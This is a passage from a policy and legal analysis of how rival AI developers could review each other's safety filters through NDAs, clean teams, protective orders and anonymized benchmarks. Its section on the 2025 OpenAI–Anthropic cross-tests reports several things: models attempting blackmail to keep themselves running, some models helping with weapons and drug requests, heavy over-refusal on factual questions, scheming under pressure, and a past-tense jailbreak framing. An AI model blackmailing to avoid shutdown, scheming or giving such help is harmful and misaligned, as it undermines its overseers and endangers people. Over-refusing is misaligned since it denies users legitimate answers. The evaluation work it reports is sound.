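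How long the duty of confidence should last depends on the information. A filter design may be out of date within a year or two, so a short term would do little harm to A. A working method for getting weapons advice out of models should stay secret for as long as it works on anyone's model. A fixed end date is also a legal risk, because some US courts have treated an expired duty of confidence as a sign that the owner had stopped protecting the secret. Many NDAs therefore set a time limit for ordinary confidential information but not for trade secrets.

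When the review ends, B normally has to return or destroy what it received and certify that it has done so. Backups make this difficult, and destroying everything would leave B unable to defend its findings if A disputed them. An outside law firm could keep one sealed copy of the working papers.

If B breaks the agreement, A can sue for breach of contract as well as for misappropriation of trade secrets. The contract claim can succeed even if the trade-secret claim fails. In 2017, a Texas jury found that the headset maker Oculus had not misappropriated trade secrets from the game company ZeniMax but had broken an NDA, and awarded $200 million for the breach. A might also ask for the agreement to include a right to inspect B's access logs and a fixed payment per breach, because its actual losses would be hard to calculate. Courts enforce such payments only if they are a reasonable estimate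 of the harm.

An NDA cannot stop a reviewer from reporting a crime. Federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation. But a weak filter might not break any law, so the agreement should list separately what B and C may tell a regulator about a dangerous flaw.

### No protection from antitrust law

An NDA keeps A's information from outsiders, but antitrust law addresses what rivals do once they have it. A plaintiff may even present the secrecy as evidence of collusion. The NDA's use restriction and list of recipients help more, because they suggest that the exchange was about safety.

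The firms may also be tempted to promise not to hire each other's reviewers. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to approach each other's employees, and the companies settled. A short, narrow promise tied to the review might be legal under the rule of reason, but a general one could be illegal per se.

### Catching a rival that cheats

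Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that B will misuse what it learns. A year later, B launches a filter much like A's. If B would certainly have launched such a filter after cheating, and had a 30% chance of inventing one honestly, then the probability that B cheated is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30), or about 15%. This is higher than A's first estimate, but honest invention is still far more likely. The resemblance is weaker evidence of cheating if the two firms were already doing similar research, because B would then have been more likely to invent the filter on its own.

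A can improve its chances by giving each reviewer a slightly different copy of a document, or by planting harmless oddities that would show up in a copied design. These tricks catch people who copy text or code, but do little against a reviewer who remembers the idea and builds it differently.

Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, had much better evidence than that when it sued Uber in February 2017. Anthony Levandowski, a leading Waymo engineer, had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a company that Uber soon bought. According to Waymo, a supplier then mistakenly copied a Waymo employee on an email with a drawing of Uber's circuit board, which resembled Waymo's own. Waymo began with more than 100 alleged trade secrets and took eight to trial. The companies settled a few days into the trial, and Waymo received Uber shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski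 later pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft and received a presidential pardon. A reviewer who had only read A's design and remembered it would leave no download records.

Suspicion without such evidence may not even get a case to trial. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued OpenAI in federal court in northern California, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI engineers to obtain source code and knowledge of how xAI runs its data centers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had not adequately alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, rather than by the people it hired.

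### When a reviewer changes jobs

A also has to consider what happens if C hires one of B's reviewers. Under a theory known as inevitable disclosure, some courts will keep a person out of a job they could hardly do without drawing on a former employer's secrets. In *PepsiCo v Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager from starting work at Quaker for about five months.

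California rejects the theory of inevitable disclosure. In *Whyte v Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court reasoned that the theory would impose a noncompete agreement on an employee who had never signed one, and California law voids nearly all noncompetes. Courts disagree mainly over whether the employer's secrets or the worker's freedom to move matters more. Federal law takes a middle position. A judge may put conditions on someone's new job, but must base them on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows", and may not override state law that protects the freedom to work.

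Several of the leading developers are based in California, so A should assume that it cannot stop a reviewer from taking a job at a rival because of what they remember. It can still enforce the duty of secrecy, and each reviewer should sign the agreement personally so that the duty still binds them after they change jobs. California courts can also act against someone who has taken files. In xAI's separate case against a former engineer, Judge Lin temporarily barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI after xAI accused him of copying confidential material.

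### The OpenAI–Anthropic tests of 2025

The main example of direct testing between frontier developers is from June and July 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Both published their results that August. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had tested Anthropic's models over a public API, the connection that customers' software uses, and that both companies had relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. An online summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models.

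| | OpenAI testing Anthropic | Anthropic testing OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Subjects | Obeying the operator's instructions, resisting jailbreaks, factual errors, scheming | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage |
| Method | Existing internal tests, including 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each and 13 scheming scenarios run 100 times each | Hand-built scenarios and automated Claude-based auditors, including 50 investigations per model of about 100 turns each |
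| Main weakness | Many tests had been designed to break OpenAI's own models; the automatic grader made mistakes | Claude models did much of the scoring; the setup may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage |

Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. In an OpenAI test that required models to keep a password secret, the two Claude models and o3 each scored a perfect 1.000. On the forbidden questions, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's researchers read the answers and attributed most of the gap to grading errors. The most effective trick against Claude was to put a harmful request in the past tense, as if it were a question about history.

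The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in the tests of factual accuracy, which did not allow web searches. On music questions, Sonnet 4 refused 81% and answered a quarter of the rest correctly, while Opus 4 refused 62% and answered half of the rest correctly. OpenAI's models answered more questions correctly but also made up more answers. The two companies' models did almost equally well overall in the scheming scenarios, which tested whether a model would misbehave under pressure and lie about it. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best.

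Anthropic's misuse tests are closest to A's biology claim. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave simulated users detailed help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. o3 and Sonnet 4 were much more cautious, but o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of extreme edge cases, while Sonnet 4 did so in under 1%. All the models attempted blackmail to keep themselves running when a scenario gave them a strong enough reason and an easy opportunity.

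These tests were run with some external safeguards relaxed, so they mostly measured what the models had been trained to refuse, not the chance that a customer could get the same help. A's claim is about everything between a request and an answer, including the filter. Anthropic also stressed that many of the misuse routes might not work in practice, according to a news story reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

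Neither account indicates that the testers saw an unreleased model, a filter design, training records or an incident file. OpenAI did not publish the terms of access or list the safeguards the companies had relaxed. It also warned against exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and had different access to the other's. It found the tests fairly easy to run and valued Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, which went beyond OpenAI's own tests.

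The exercise had few visible consequences. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it said improved on several of the weaknesses the tests had found. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon after the tests, in a dispute over its terms of use. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said at the time that the dispute was unrelated to the tests. A safety team's access can therefore depend on how the rest of its company behaves.

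### The second deal that fell through

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published another round. They came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026, The Information reported that September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese news brief on the story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms. The agreement would have been legally binding and given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Both would have promised not to keep the other's data.

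The talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", according to press coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan, who writes for investors, suspects two obstacles: a tester with enough access to the model could use its answers for distillation, and a rival's written warning would become evidence against a company that released its model anyway. Musk had raised the second problem himself, saying that "the liability in that case would be enormous". Both explanations are plausible, but neither company has confirmed them. Distillation is the less convincing one because the deal covered only models that any customer could already query, although relaxed safeguards or unusually high usage limits would make it more convincing.

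Since then, the companies have moved toward an intermediary. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on September 15 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the three were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. They hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

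### The biology review under an NDA

An NDA allows A to show B and C anything it likes, but in practice A will show them only what it is willing for them to remember. The 2025 exercise and the failed deal both covered only released models. That access would let B and C attack A's system from outside but not examine how A tested it.

Even those attacks need more than the 2025 arrangement provided. B and C should send the same requests with the filter on and off. Suppose they send 300 requests, and the model answers 60 with the filter off and none with it on. The filter stopped all 60, but at 95% confidence it could still miss about 5% of the dangerous requests that the model would otherwise answer. If the model refuses all 300 with the filter off, the reviewers learn nothing about how well the filter works.

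Direct sharing is weakest at preventing leaks. B and C could each benefit from A's designs, and A would struggle to detect or prove misuse. Separate agreements between each pair of firms would make this worse, because the terms would differ and A might have no contract with the firm that ends up with its information. Three developers would need three agreements, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum would need 15. A single agreement that everyone signs would be better.

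The review would probably be lawful if the firms kept to technical information, but the NDA would add little to their defense.

A bad finding would have only the consequences the firms wrote into the contract. B and C should insist on a right to publish their conclusions after a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, with A able to remove only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. A will probably want more control than that. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), and neither has more reason to trust a competitor than an outside evaluator. Without a right to publish, B and C could still warn A in writing, which would give A's lawyers a reason to take the warning seriously but also a reason to advise against the next review.

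An NDA is therefore good enough for sharing attacks on a released model, because B and C learn little that they could not learn as customers. It is a poor way to share filter designs, test methods and incident records, at least with the people who build competing filters.

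## Running a clean team

Companies that plan to merge often have to show each other information that an NDA cannot adequately protect. For example, a buyer wants to know what a rival charges each customer before buying it, but if the deal collapses, the buyer will be competing for those customers. Usually, a clean team reads the data and tells the buyer's managers only what they need to value the business or plan the merger. A's biology review poses a similar problem, because A wants to keep its filter design away from the people who build B's filter.

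### Why merging firms remain rivals

Two firms that sign a merger agreement are still competitors until the deal closes. Larger US deals also come under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which requires the firms to notify the Justice Department and the FTC and wait while the agencies decide whether to object. A buyer that takes control of its target during the waiting period is "gun-jumping" and can face a daily penalty.

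The Act and Section 1 of the Sherman Act overlap, but Naughton (2006) points out important differences in *Gun-Jumping and Premerger Information Exchange*. A buyer that takes control before the waiting period ends violates the Act even if nobody is harmed. A Section 1 violation generally requires harm to competition, and Section 1 applies until closing. Exchanging information is mainly a Section 1 problem, though it can also help a buyer take control early. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that clearance under the Act does not make later exchanges safe.

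Section 1 would apply to peer reviewers, but the Act would not, because they are not buying anything. Merger practice is useful to them mainly because lawyers have spent decades working out how merging rivals can share secrets.

### Setting up the team

FTC staff described much of the standard procedure in guidance published in March 2018. The seller's lawyers typically start by sorting documents into those the buyer's deal staff may read, those only the clean team may read, and those the seller will not share. Current prices, costs, customer details and strategic plans usually go to the clean team. The seller can make some documents less sensitive by removing names, combining figures or using older data. Sellers often make the mistake of checking each document separately. If one file lists customers by region and another gives discounts by region, the two together might reveal what a particular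 customer pays. FTC staff advise sellers to look for such combinations, including in files they add later.

The buyer then chooses the members. It can hire outside consultants, use its own employees who have no commercial role, or bring back former staff. Consultants give more protection but can be expensive, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The FTC staff would exclude anyone responsible for pricing, strategy or competitive planning, and want outside lawyers to vet every member. Firms can go wrong by vetting only the original members, or by relying on job titles, since someone in "business operations" may spend half the week on pricing.

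The next step is the clean-team agreement, which may be a separate contract or an addition to the NDA. It should name the members and state what they may read and for what purpose, who may receive their report, and who must approve the report first. The companies can sign on everyone's behalf, but having each member sign too is safer, since a member who has never read the rules is likely to break them. Firms in a hurry tend to neglect the terms that apply if the deal fails, even though they will need those terms most in that case.

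The seller can now open the data room, usually a restricted website that records who views each file. It can show the most sensitive material in a physical room or explain it orally. The law firm Kramer Levin suggests oral presentations, as close to signing as practical, when a buyer needs to understand a target's valuable technology. The seller should prevent members from downloading or emailing files. Even then, a badly redacted document can reveal what it was meant to hide, and members may save their notes to a shared drive that the sales department can open.

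### From analysis to cooling-off

The team should start its analysis with a written list of questions, such as whether the target's ten largest contracts are profitable. It can study the seller's data alone or compare them with the buyer's. The comparison is more useful but exposes more information. Each new request for data should refer to a question on the list, because teams often ask for extra data and a few weeks later can't explain why they needed much of it.

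Lawyers then screen the draft report. The buyer's lawyers can do this alone, but the seller is better protected if its own lawyers see the draft first. The screening is pointless if a team member has already told a manager the findings informally.

The final report to managers should contain what FTC staff call "blinded, aggregated" information. This might mean averages, ranges or a yes-or-no answer. An average can still reveal confidential information. If one customer buys 90% of a product, the average price is close to what that customer pays.

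When the bidding or the planning ends, the team destroys the data. The FTC staff recommend clear instructions for doing this, consequences for ignoring them and a check that everyone has complied. Companies often delete the seller's files but forget the spreadsheets they made from them, so the agreement should also require the team to destroy its own analysis.

If the deal fails, clean team members need to stay out of competing roles for a while. The FTC guidance sets no length for this cooling-off period, but agreements often set it at six months to a year. The length could instead depend on how quickly the data go out of date, which is more logical but harder to enforce. The cooling-off period should start when a member last had access to the data. If it starts when the agreement is signed, a long negotiation can use up most of it.

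Someone also has to check that people follow the rules. Kramer Levin notes that procedures give little protection if people ignore them. If lawyers discover an improper exchange, FTC staff expect them to stop it and find out how the recipients used the information. The staff also prefer that the lawyers report the exchange before the agency finds it.

### Where regulators and courts have drawn the line

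In 2005, the health insurers UnitedHealth and PacifiCare were negotiating a merger while both were also negotiating prices with Omnicare, a large pharmacy company. PacifiCare got a much better deal from Omnicare, and UnitedHealth switched to PacifiCare's contract after the merger. Omnicare sued, alleging that the insurers had conspired against it. *Omnicare, Inc. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2011), the appeals court's opinion by Judge Tinder, describes how an actuary from a UnitedHealth affiliate met PacifiCare's staff and wrote a report on the risks of its Medicare drug plans. PacifiCare's outside lawyers removed details they considered competitively sensitive. UnitedHealth's outside lawyers then reviewed the report and sent it to a few executives, but not to the person Omnicare had identified as overseeing the pharmacy contracts. The actuary did no further work on the drug plans.

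The insurers won without a trial. The court held that these exchanges, and Omnicare's other evidence, could not support a reasonable inference of conspiracy. It noted the report's general language, such as the statement that PacifiCare "appears to have appropriately priced" some differences in benefits. Although the safeguards helped the insurers win, they did not prevent the lawsuit, which lasted more than four years and produced millions of pages of documents and nearly 60 depositions.

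The particleboard makers Flakeboard and SierraPine went far beyond sharing information. Flakeboard agreed in January 2014 to buy three of SierraPine's mills but did not want to run the one in Springfield, Oregon. According to the complaint in the Federal Register (2014), SierraPine closed that mill in March, more than five months before the waiting period ended. It also gave Flakeboard the names, contact details and purchases of the mill's customers, and Flakeboard passed them to its sales staff. The companies abandoned the deal in September after the Justice Department raised concerns about a different product. By then the mill had been shut for six months. They agreed to pay $3.8 million in penalties, and Flakeboard gave up another $1.15 million in profits.

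While buying PT Portugal, the telecoms company Altice obtained veto rights over the target's ordinary business decisions, gave instructions on a marketing campaign and received detailed commercial information without a confidentiality agreement. The European Commission fined Altice €124.5 million in 2018, half for failing to notify the deal in time and half for carrying it out too early. The courts upheld most of the decision (Cleary Gottlieb, *European Court of Justice Confirms Altice's Gun-Jumping Violation*, 2023), but cut the fine by €6.22 million in 2021 (Slaughter and May, *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter*) and by a further €3.1 million in 2023 (White & Case, *Gun-jumping in M&A*), leaving about €115 million. The Court of Justice treated the information exchange as evidence of control but left open whether an exchange alone could count as gun-jumping (Hengeler Mueller, 2024).

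Three American oil producers had a data room but misused it. Verdun and its sister company XCL agreed in July 2021 to buy EP Energy for about $1.4 billion. The Justice Department's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Equitable Relief* (2025) alleges that XCL halted EP's new drilling and that EP sent daily operating reports to XCL's and Verdun's commercial staff. A Verdun sales employee used figures from the data room to suggest changes to EP's prices, and EP sought that employee's approval for new customer contracts. This went on for 94 days. In January 2025 the companies agreed to pay $5,684,377, a record for illegal coordination before a merger, according to the Justice Department's *Oil Companies to Pay Record Civil Penalty*. EP owed half of it, so a firm that discloses its secrets can be penalized along with the firm that uses them.

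The settlement also sets conditions for sharing sensitive information in the companies' future deals. Under the Justice Department's proposed *Final Judgment* (2025), the information must be necessary for evaluating the deal or planning the merger, and antitrust lawyers must supervise the exchange. The companies must also sign an NDA that limits use to those purposes, keeps the information from anyone directly responsible for marketing, pricing or selling a competing product, and requires its destruction if the deal fails.

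These cases are better evidence about firms that ignored the rules than about how well clean teams work. Naughton found that US agencies had brought ten cases over premerger conduct in the previous 15 years. All ten alleged fairly egregious conduct and ended in settlement. If a careful team leaked one useful idea, the leak would probably never appear in the record.

### Attorneys' eyes only

Courts face a related problem when rivals sue each other, because each side may need the other's secrets to prove its case. A judge can issue a protective order that restricts who sees those secrets. Under the strictest kind, "attorneys' eyes only", a company's outside lawyers and approved independent experts may read the material, but its executives and engineers may not. In-house lawyers may also be excluded if they take part in competitive decisions. The other side normally learns who the experts are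 and can object to them.

The federal court in northern California has a model order for patent cases, and some of its features would suit A. Reviewers read source code in a secured room, on a computer with no internet connection. Anyone who sees the most sensitive technical material may not help draft patents in the same field until two years after the case ends. This cooling-off period covers only that activity, so people can still do the rest of their job.

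The order still depends on people handling documents properly. In a patent case between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's outside law firm sent its client an expert report without fully removing the terms of Apple's license with Nokia, and the report reached dozens of Samsung employees. The leak surfaced after a Samsung executive, according to Nokia, said in licensing talks that he knew the terms. In 2014 the court ordered the law firm to pay about $2 million in costs.

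An attorneys'-eyes-only order has two advantages over a merger clean team. A judge can punish a violation, and the experts' work leads to a decision that binds both companies, even though neither company's engineers have seen all the evidence. A private peer review has no judge. A, B and C could name an arbitrator in their contract to settle disputes about access and leaks, but an arbitrator would be slower to act and could not jail anyone for contempt.

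### Applying the model to AI developers

Most signed mergers eventually close, and the target's secrets then belong to the buyer. The cooling-off period protects the target in the less likely case that the deal fails. But A and B will still be rivals after the biology review, so every review ends the way a failed merger does. Reviews also recur, and someone who reviews A this year and C next year will soon know more about the industry's filters than almost anyone who builds them.

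A safety clean team also needs to exclude different people than a merger team does. A merger team can do without salespeople because accountants and lawyers can read a contract just as well. The conditions in the oil settlement would keep B's sales staff from seeing A's filter design but would allow the engineer who builds B's filter to see it. Some lawyers would exclude more people, and a briefing on JD Supra includes those involved in product development among the people to exclude. That would protect A much better, but it would also remove most of the people at B who could tell whether the filter works.

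Blended findings are also less useful here than in an acquisition. A buyer may be satisfied to learn that a target's prices are roughly in line with the market, but a statement that A "appears to have appropriately tested" its filter would not help B, C or the public much. The finding that matters might be that the filter fails in Portuguese, which a blended statement would leave out. The team should therefore write a full report for A and a short one for B and C that states whether the evidence supports A's claim and which kinds of request it covers.

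A neutral lawyer, rather than A's lawyers, should decide what to remove from either report. In a merger, the buyer can abandon the deal if the seller's lawyers cut details and leave the rest too vague, but B and C have no such leverage. A's lawyers could mark trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The neutral lawyer should then decide whether to remove them, keep a record of each cut, and refuse any that would change the conclusion.

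A also has less reason to cooperate than a seller, who wants the buyer's money. Even sellers hold back information, and Naughton warns that they may exaggerate antitrust concerns when their real worry is how the buyer will use the information if the deal fails. A developer could easily do the same, so the lawyers who supervise the review should ask A to explain each refusal in writing and say whether the reason is antitrust, commercial secrecy or danger to the public.

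Leaks would also be harder to discover than in a merger. Agencies reviewing a merger can demand the firms' internal documents, which may reveal an improper exchange. This is how the FTC found one between the chief executives of two hair-transplant companies, although it did not challenge their merger. Nobody would routinely read B's emails after a peer review, so the contract should let an outside auditor check the data room's logs and confirm that B has kept reviewers away from competing work.

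### The staffing problem

If five developers each have one review a year, and each review takes six specialists six weeks, the total is 5 × 6 × 6 = 180 reviewer-weeks. The industry could easily afford this, since it is equivalent to about three and a half people working all year.

The cooling-off period takes up much more of specialists' time. If each review uses new people, who must then avoid competing work for a year, 30 people start a cooling-off period every year and 30 are in one at any time. Each week of reviewing therefore keeps a specialist from almost nine weeks of their usual work.

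The number of people who could do these reviews is hard to estimate. If the five developers had 150 employees who understood biology safeguards well enough to judge a rival's, the cooling-off period would keep a fifth of them off their normal work. They could test cyber safeguards or study something else in the meantime. But their normal work on biology filters makes models safer, so a review program that took this many people away from it might do more harm than good.

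The total falls quickly if the rules are less strict:

| Arrangement for five yearly reviews | Specialists kept off competing work at any time |
|---|---|
| Six new reviewers each time, one-year bar | 30 |
| Six new reviewers each time, six-month bar | 15 |
| Only two of the six see protected designs, one-year bar for those two | 10 |
| Only two of the six see protected designs, six-month bar for those two | 5 |
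| The same six people review all five developers, one-year bar | 6, for as long as they do the job |

A shorter bar is the simplest change. A six-month bar would keep B from copying a filter design immediately, though it would not make the design harmless. The bar should be B's promise about how it assigns its staff, because under California's rule against noncompetes, A could not rely on a bar that stopped a reviewer from quitting to join C.

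Narrowing the scope helps even more. In the third and fourth rows of the table, four of the six reviewers attack A's system from outside and learn little that a determined customer could not, so they need no bar. The other two read the filter design, check how A tested it and suggest new attacks to their colleagues. Those suggestions can reveal the design, so the two should mix them with ordinary suggestions.

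A permanent team of six would also take few people away from their normal work, with each member spending 30 weeks a year on reviews. But all six would know the secrets of five developers, which would make them very attractive to recruiters and spies, and they would gradually lose the experience of building safeguards that made them peers.

### Finding reviewers outside the rivals

Retired and former employees avoid part of the problem because they have no competing job to return to. Merging companies can use them because knowledge of an industry such as cement stays useful for years. Frontier AI is so young that few of its specialists have retired, and someone who left two years ago may know mainly about attacks that no longer work. Many former employees also own shares in the developer they left. A former employee of B who still holds B's stock would profit if a harsh report delayed A's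 release, so the team should exclude people with a large stake in any developer.

Academics are a better source, especially for biology. A virologist who has never built a filter can still judge whether A's test requests resemble what a dangerous person would ask, and whether a partial answer would help them. Professors also serve as independent experts in patent cases under attorneys'-eyes-only orders. They still need checking for consulting work and research grants from developers, and their students may be hoping for jobs at one. Academics also want to publish, so the agreement could let them publish general lessons about testing after a delay, while protecting A's design and any working attacks. But few will have run safeguards for a product with hundreds of millions of users, so they may miss problems that B's engineers would spot immediately.

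An AI agent could do some of the reading, and its working memory would be easier to erase afterward than an engineer's. But A would not want B's model to process A's secrets on B's computers, and B would have little reason to trust a review by A's model. An open-weight model running inside the data room would be more acceptable to both, though human experts would still have to check its conclusions.

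The most promising arrangement uses both outsiders and the rivals' own specialists but gives them different access. B's and C's engineers would write the questions, much as a company's engineers help its outside experts prepare for a patent case. They might ask whether A tested translated requests, how it chose its cutoff for blocking an answer, and how it handled requests just below that cutoff. Academics and former employees would find the answers in the data room and report only the conclusions. The engineers would need no cooling-off period because they would never see A's design.

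B's engineers would write worse questions because they couldn't see the filter. The outsiders could partly make up for this by asking follow-up questions, but these would have to go through the neutral lawyer. If an outsider asked B how to fool a filter that monitors a particular signal inside the model, B would learn what A was trying to hide.

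## Publishing pooled figures that hide each contributor

Some of what a clean team would learn about A, such as how often its filter fails, can be expressed as a number. If other developers measure the same thing, they can all pool their numbers. To do this, they would need an aggregator, an intermediary that collects data from several firms and publishes only combined figures. Nobody at B or C would see A's files, so nobody would need a cooling-off period. Pooling figures this way is known as anonymized benchmarking, and trade associations and survey firms have long done it with pay, costs and prices.

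### Running a benchmark

If five developers want to compare their miss rates (the share of dangerous biology requests that get past their filters), they first have to agree on what counts as a miss. Their average will mean very little if one developer counts only complete recipes and another counts any useful hint. The aggregator can settle some of these disagreements by writing the test requests itself, and it should keep them secret so that nobody can tune a filter to them.

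Each developer then submits its results by a fixed date. Counts are better than percentages, because 2 misses in 100 requests and 200 in 10,000 are both 2%, but the second is much stronger evidence.

The aggregator checks the submissions before using them. It can compare them with the previous round, ask about sudden changes and rerun a sample of the requests. Without these checks, A could submit results from an experimental filter that no customer has. Contributors can also distort a benchmark together. In June, the Justice Department and 17 state attorneys general sued the egg producers Cal-Maine, Hickman's and Versova, alleging that they coordinated to manipulate a benchmark and so raised egg prices across the country (Justice Department, 2026).

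Next, the aggregator withholds any figure that would expose a contributor. It also has to check whether readers could work out that figure by subtraction. Suppose it reports 40 incidents in total, 22 of them involving cyberattacks and 11 involving chemistry, and leaves the biology figure blank because only one developer had biology incidents. Readers can work out that the missing figure is 7, so the aggregator has to withhold a second figure too.

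Finally, the aggregator sends back averages or ranges, and it may tell each contributor privately where it ranks. Contributors often want the ranking most. A contributor learns more from hearing it ranked fourth out of five than from seeing the average, but a ranking also reveals more about the others.

### Why the old rule required five contributors

Until 2023, US firms had an official recipe for surveys of this kind. The Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission's *Statement of Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy* created a safety zone for surveys of health-care prices and pay. The agencies would not challenge a survey, "absent extraordinary circumstances", if it met these conditions:

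- A third party, such as a university or trade association, managed the survey.
- The contributors' data were more than three months old.
- Each published statistic used data from at least five providers, none of which accounted for more than 25% of it by weight, and recipients could not identify any provider's figures.

The agencies extended this framework beyond health care, as Vote, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *To Share or Not to Share*, point out.

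The number of contributors matters because, with only two, each can work out the other's figure from the average. If A's miss rate is 2% and B's is 6%, the average is 4%. A can double the average and subtract its own rate to get B's rate, 2 × 4% − 2% = 6%.

If C joins with a miss rate of 10%, the average of the three is 6%. A can calculate that B's and C's rates add up to 3 × 6 − 2 = 16%, an average of 8%, but it cannot tell which of them is worse. However, anyone can test a released model, and if A has a rough estimate of B's rate, it can subtract that from 16% to get a rough estimate of C's.

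With five contributors, A learns only the average of the other four, provided they keep their own figures private. If D and E have published their miss rates, A, B and C have only as much protection as they would in a group of three. If four of the five share their rates with each other, they can calculate the fifth developer's rate exactly.

Changes in membership can also expose a contributor. Suppose five developers' rates average 5%, a sixth developer joins, and the next average is 6%. If the original five rates have not changed, the newcomer's rate must be 6 × 6% − 5 × 5% = 11%. The aggregator can hide that rate by waiting until several firms have joined before it updates the figure.

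The 25% limit deals with contributors that dominate a statistic. Suppose the aggregator weights each developer by how many biology requests it receives, and A receives 80% while B, C, D and E receive 5% each. A misses 1% and each of the others misses 5%, so the weighted average is 1.8%. B can subtract its own share of 0.25 points and divide the remaining 1.55 by 0.8 to learn that A's miss rate is at most about 1.9%, whatever the miss rates of C, D and E.

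The aggregator could avoid this problem by weighting all five developers equally, at 20% of the statistic each. But the result would then describe the average developer, and the public has more reason to care about the average request.

Frontier AI has few potential contributors. If two of the Frontier Model Forum's six members declined to submit a figure, a benchmark limited to its members could not meet the old minimum of five contributors.

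### Blurring the result with noise

An aggregator can add random noise to a figure instead of withholding it. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, is a method for deciding how much noise to add. It guarantees that changing one contributor's data makes any published result at most *e*^ε times as likely as before. The aggregator chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, which limits what a reader of the result can learn about any one contributor.

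Each of the five miss rates lies between 0 and 1, so changing one developer's rate can move the average by at most 1/5, or 0.2. The usual method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The scale of the noise is the largest possible change in the average divided by epsilon. With epsilon set to 1, the scale is 0.2, and the standard deviation, which is √2 times the scale, is about 0.28.

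That is 28 percentage points. If the true average were 6%, the published figure would be wrong by more than 20 points over a third of the time and would often be negative, so nobody could use it to judge a filter.

With 500 contributors, each could move the average by only 0.002, and the standard deviation would fall to about 0.0028, a hundredth of what it was. This is why differential privacy works well for large populations. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census.

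Five developers could reduce the noise in other ways, but each has a serious drawback. Capping every rate at 10% would cut the standard deviation to 2.8 points, but that is still almost half of a true average of 6%, and a developer that missed 15% would be recorded as missing 10%. Raising epsilon to 10 would achieve the same reduction without a cap, but the factor would then be about 22,000, which is almost no guarantee. Repeating the benchmark also weakens privacy, because four quarterly results at an epsilon of 1 can add up to an epsilon of 4.

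Counting each test request or each customer as a contributor would protect individual customers but do almost nothing to hide A's own rate, because with thousands of contributors the noise would be tiny. That could still be worthwhile for pooled figures on banned accounts, where customers' privacy matters too.

### Calculating without showing the inputs

An aggregator that holds five developers' raw figures is a target for hackers, and the developers may not trust it. Secure multiparty computation lets them calculate a joint result without giving their figures to anyone. In its simplest form, called additive secret sharing, each developer splits its figure into random pieces that reveal nothing on their own.

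Suppose A had 12 incidents last year, B had 7 and C had 30. Everyone agrees to keep only the last two digits of any sum. Each developer splits its count into three pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Sum, last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 45 | 81 | 86 | 12 |
| B's count | 63 | 20 | 24 | 7 |
| C's count | 9 | 55 | 66 | 30 |
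| Total of the pieces, last two digits | 17 | 56 | 76 | 49 |

A sees a 63 from B and a 9 from C. Both look random to A because it doesn't have the other pieces needed to interpret them. Each developer adds up its own column and announces the total. The totals are 17, 56 and 76, which add up to 149, and the last two digits give the correct answer, 49 incidents.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city and local employers, used a similar method to measure the pay gap between men and women. Employers were reluctant to hand over their payroll figures, so computer scientists at Boston University built a web page that masked each figure with a random number before it left the employer's browser. The university received the masked figures and only the council could unlock the random numbers, so neither could read an employer's data on its own. Sixty-nine employers with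 about 112,600 workers took part in 2016, and the results showed that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned. The employers still had to trust the university and the council not to combine what they held.

The method hides the inputs but doesn't check whether they are accurate. If C enters 3 incidents instead of 30, the total comes out as 22 and nobody can tell that anything is wrong. An ordinary aggregator could at least ask C why its count had fallen by 90%. AI developers could address this by having an independent auditor inspect each developer's records on site and digitally sign the count, and by having the calculation accept only signed counts.

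Secure computation also does not stop anyone from drawing inferences from the result. A knows it had 12 of the 49 incidents, so it can work out that B and C had 37 between them. In Boston, this kind of subtraction was almost useless because there were 69 employers, but five AI developers would still face the small-group problem.

### What guides surveys now

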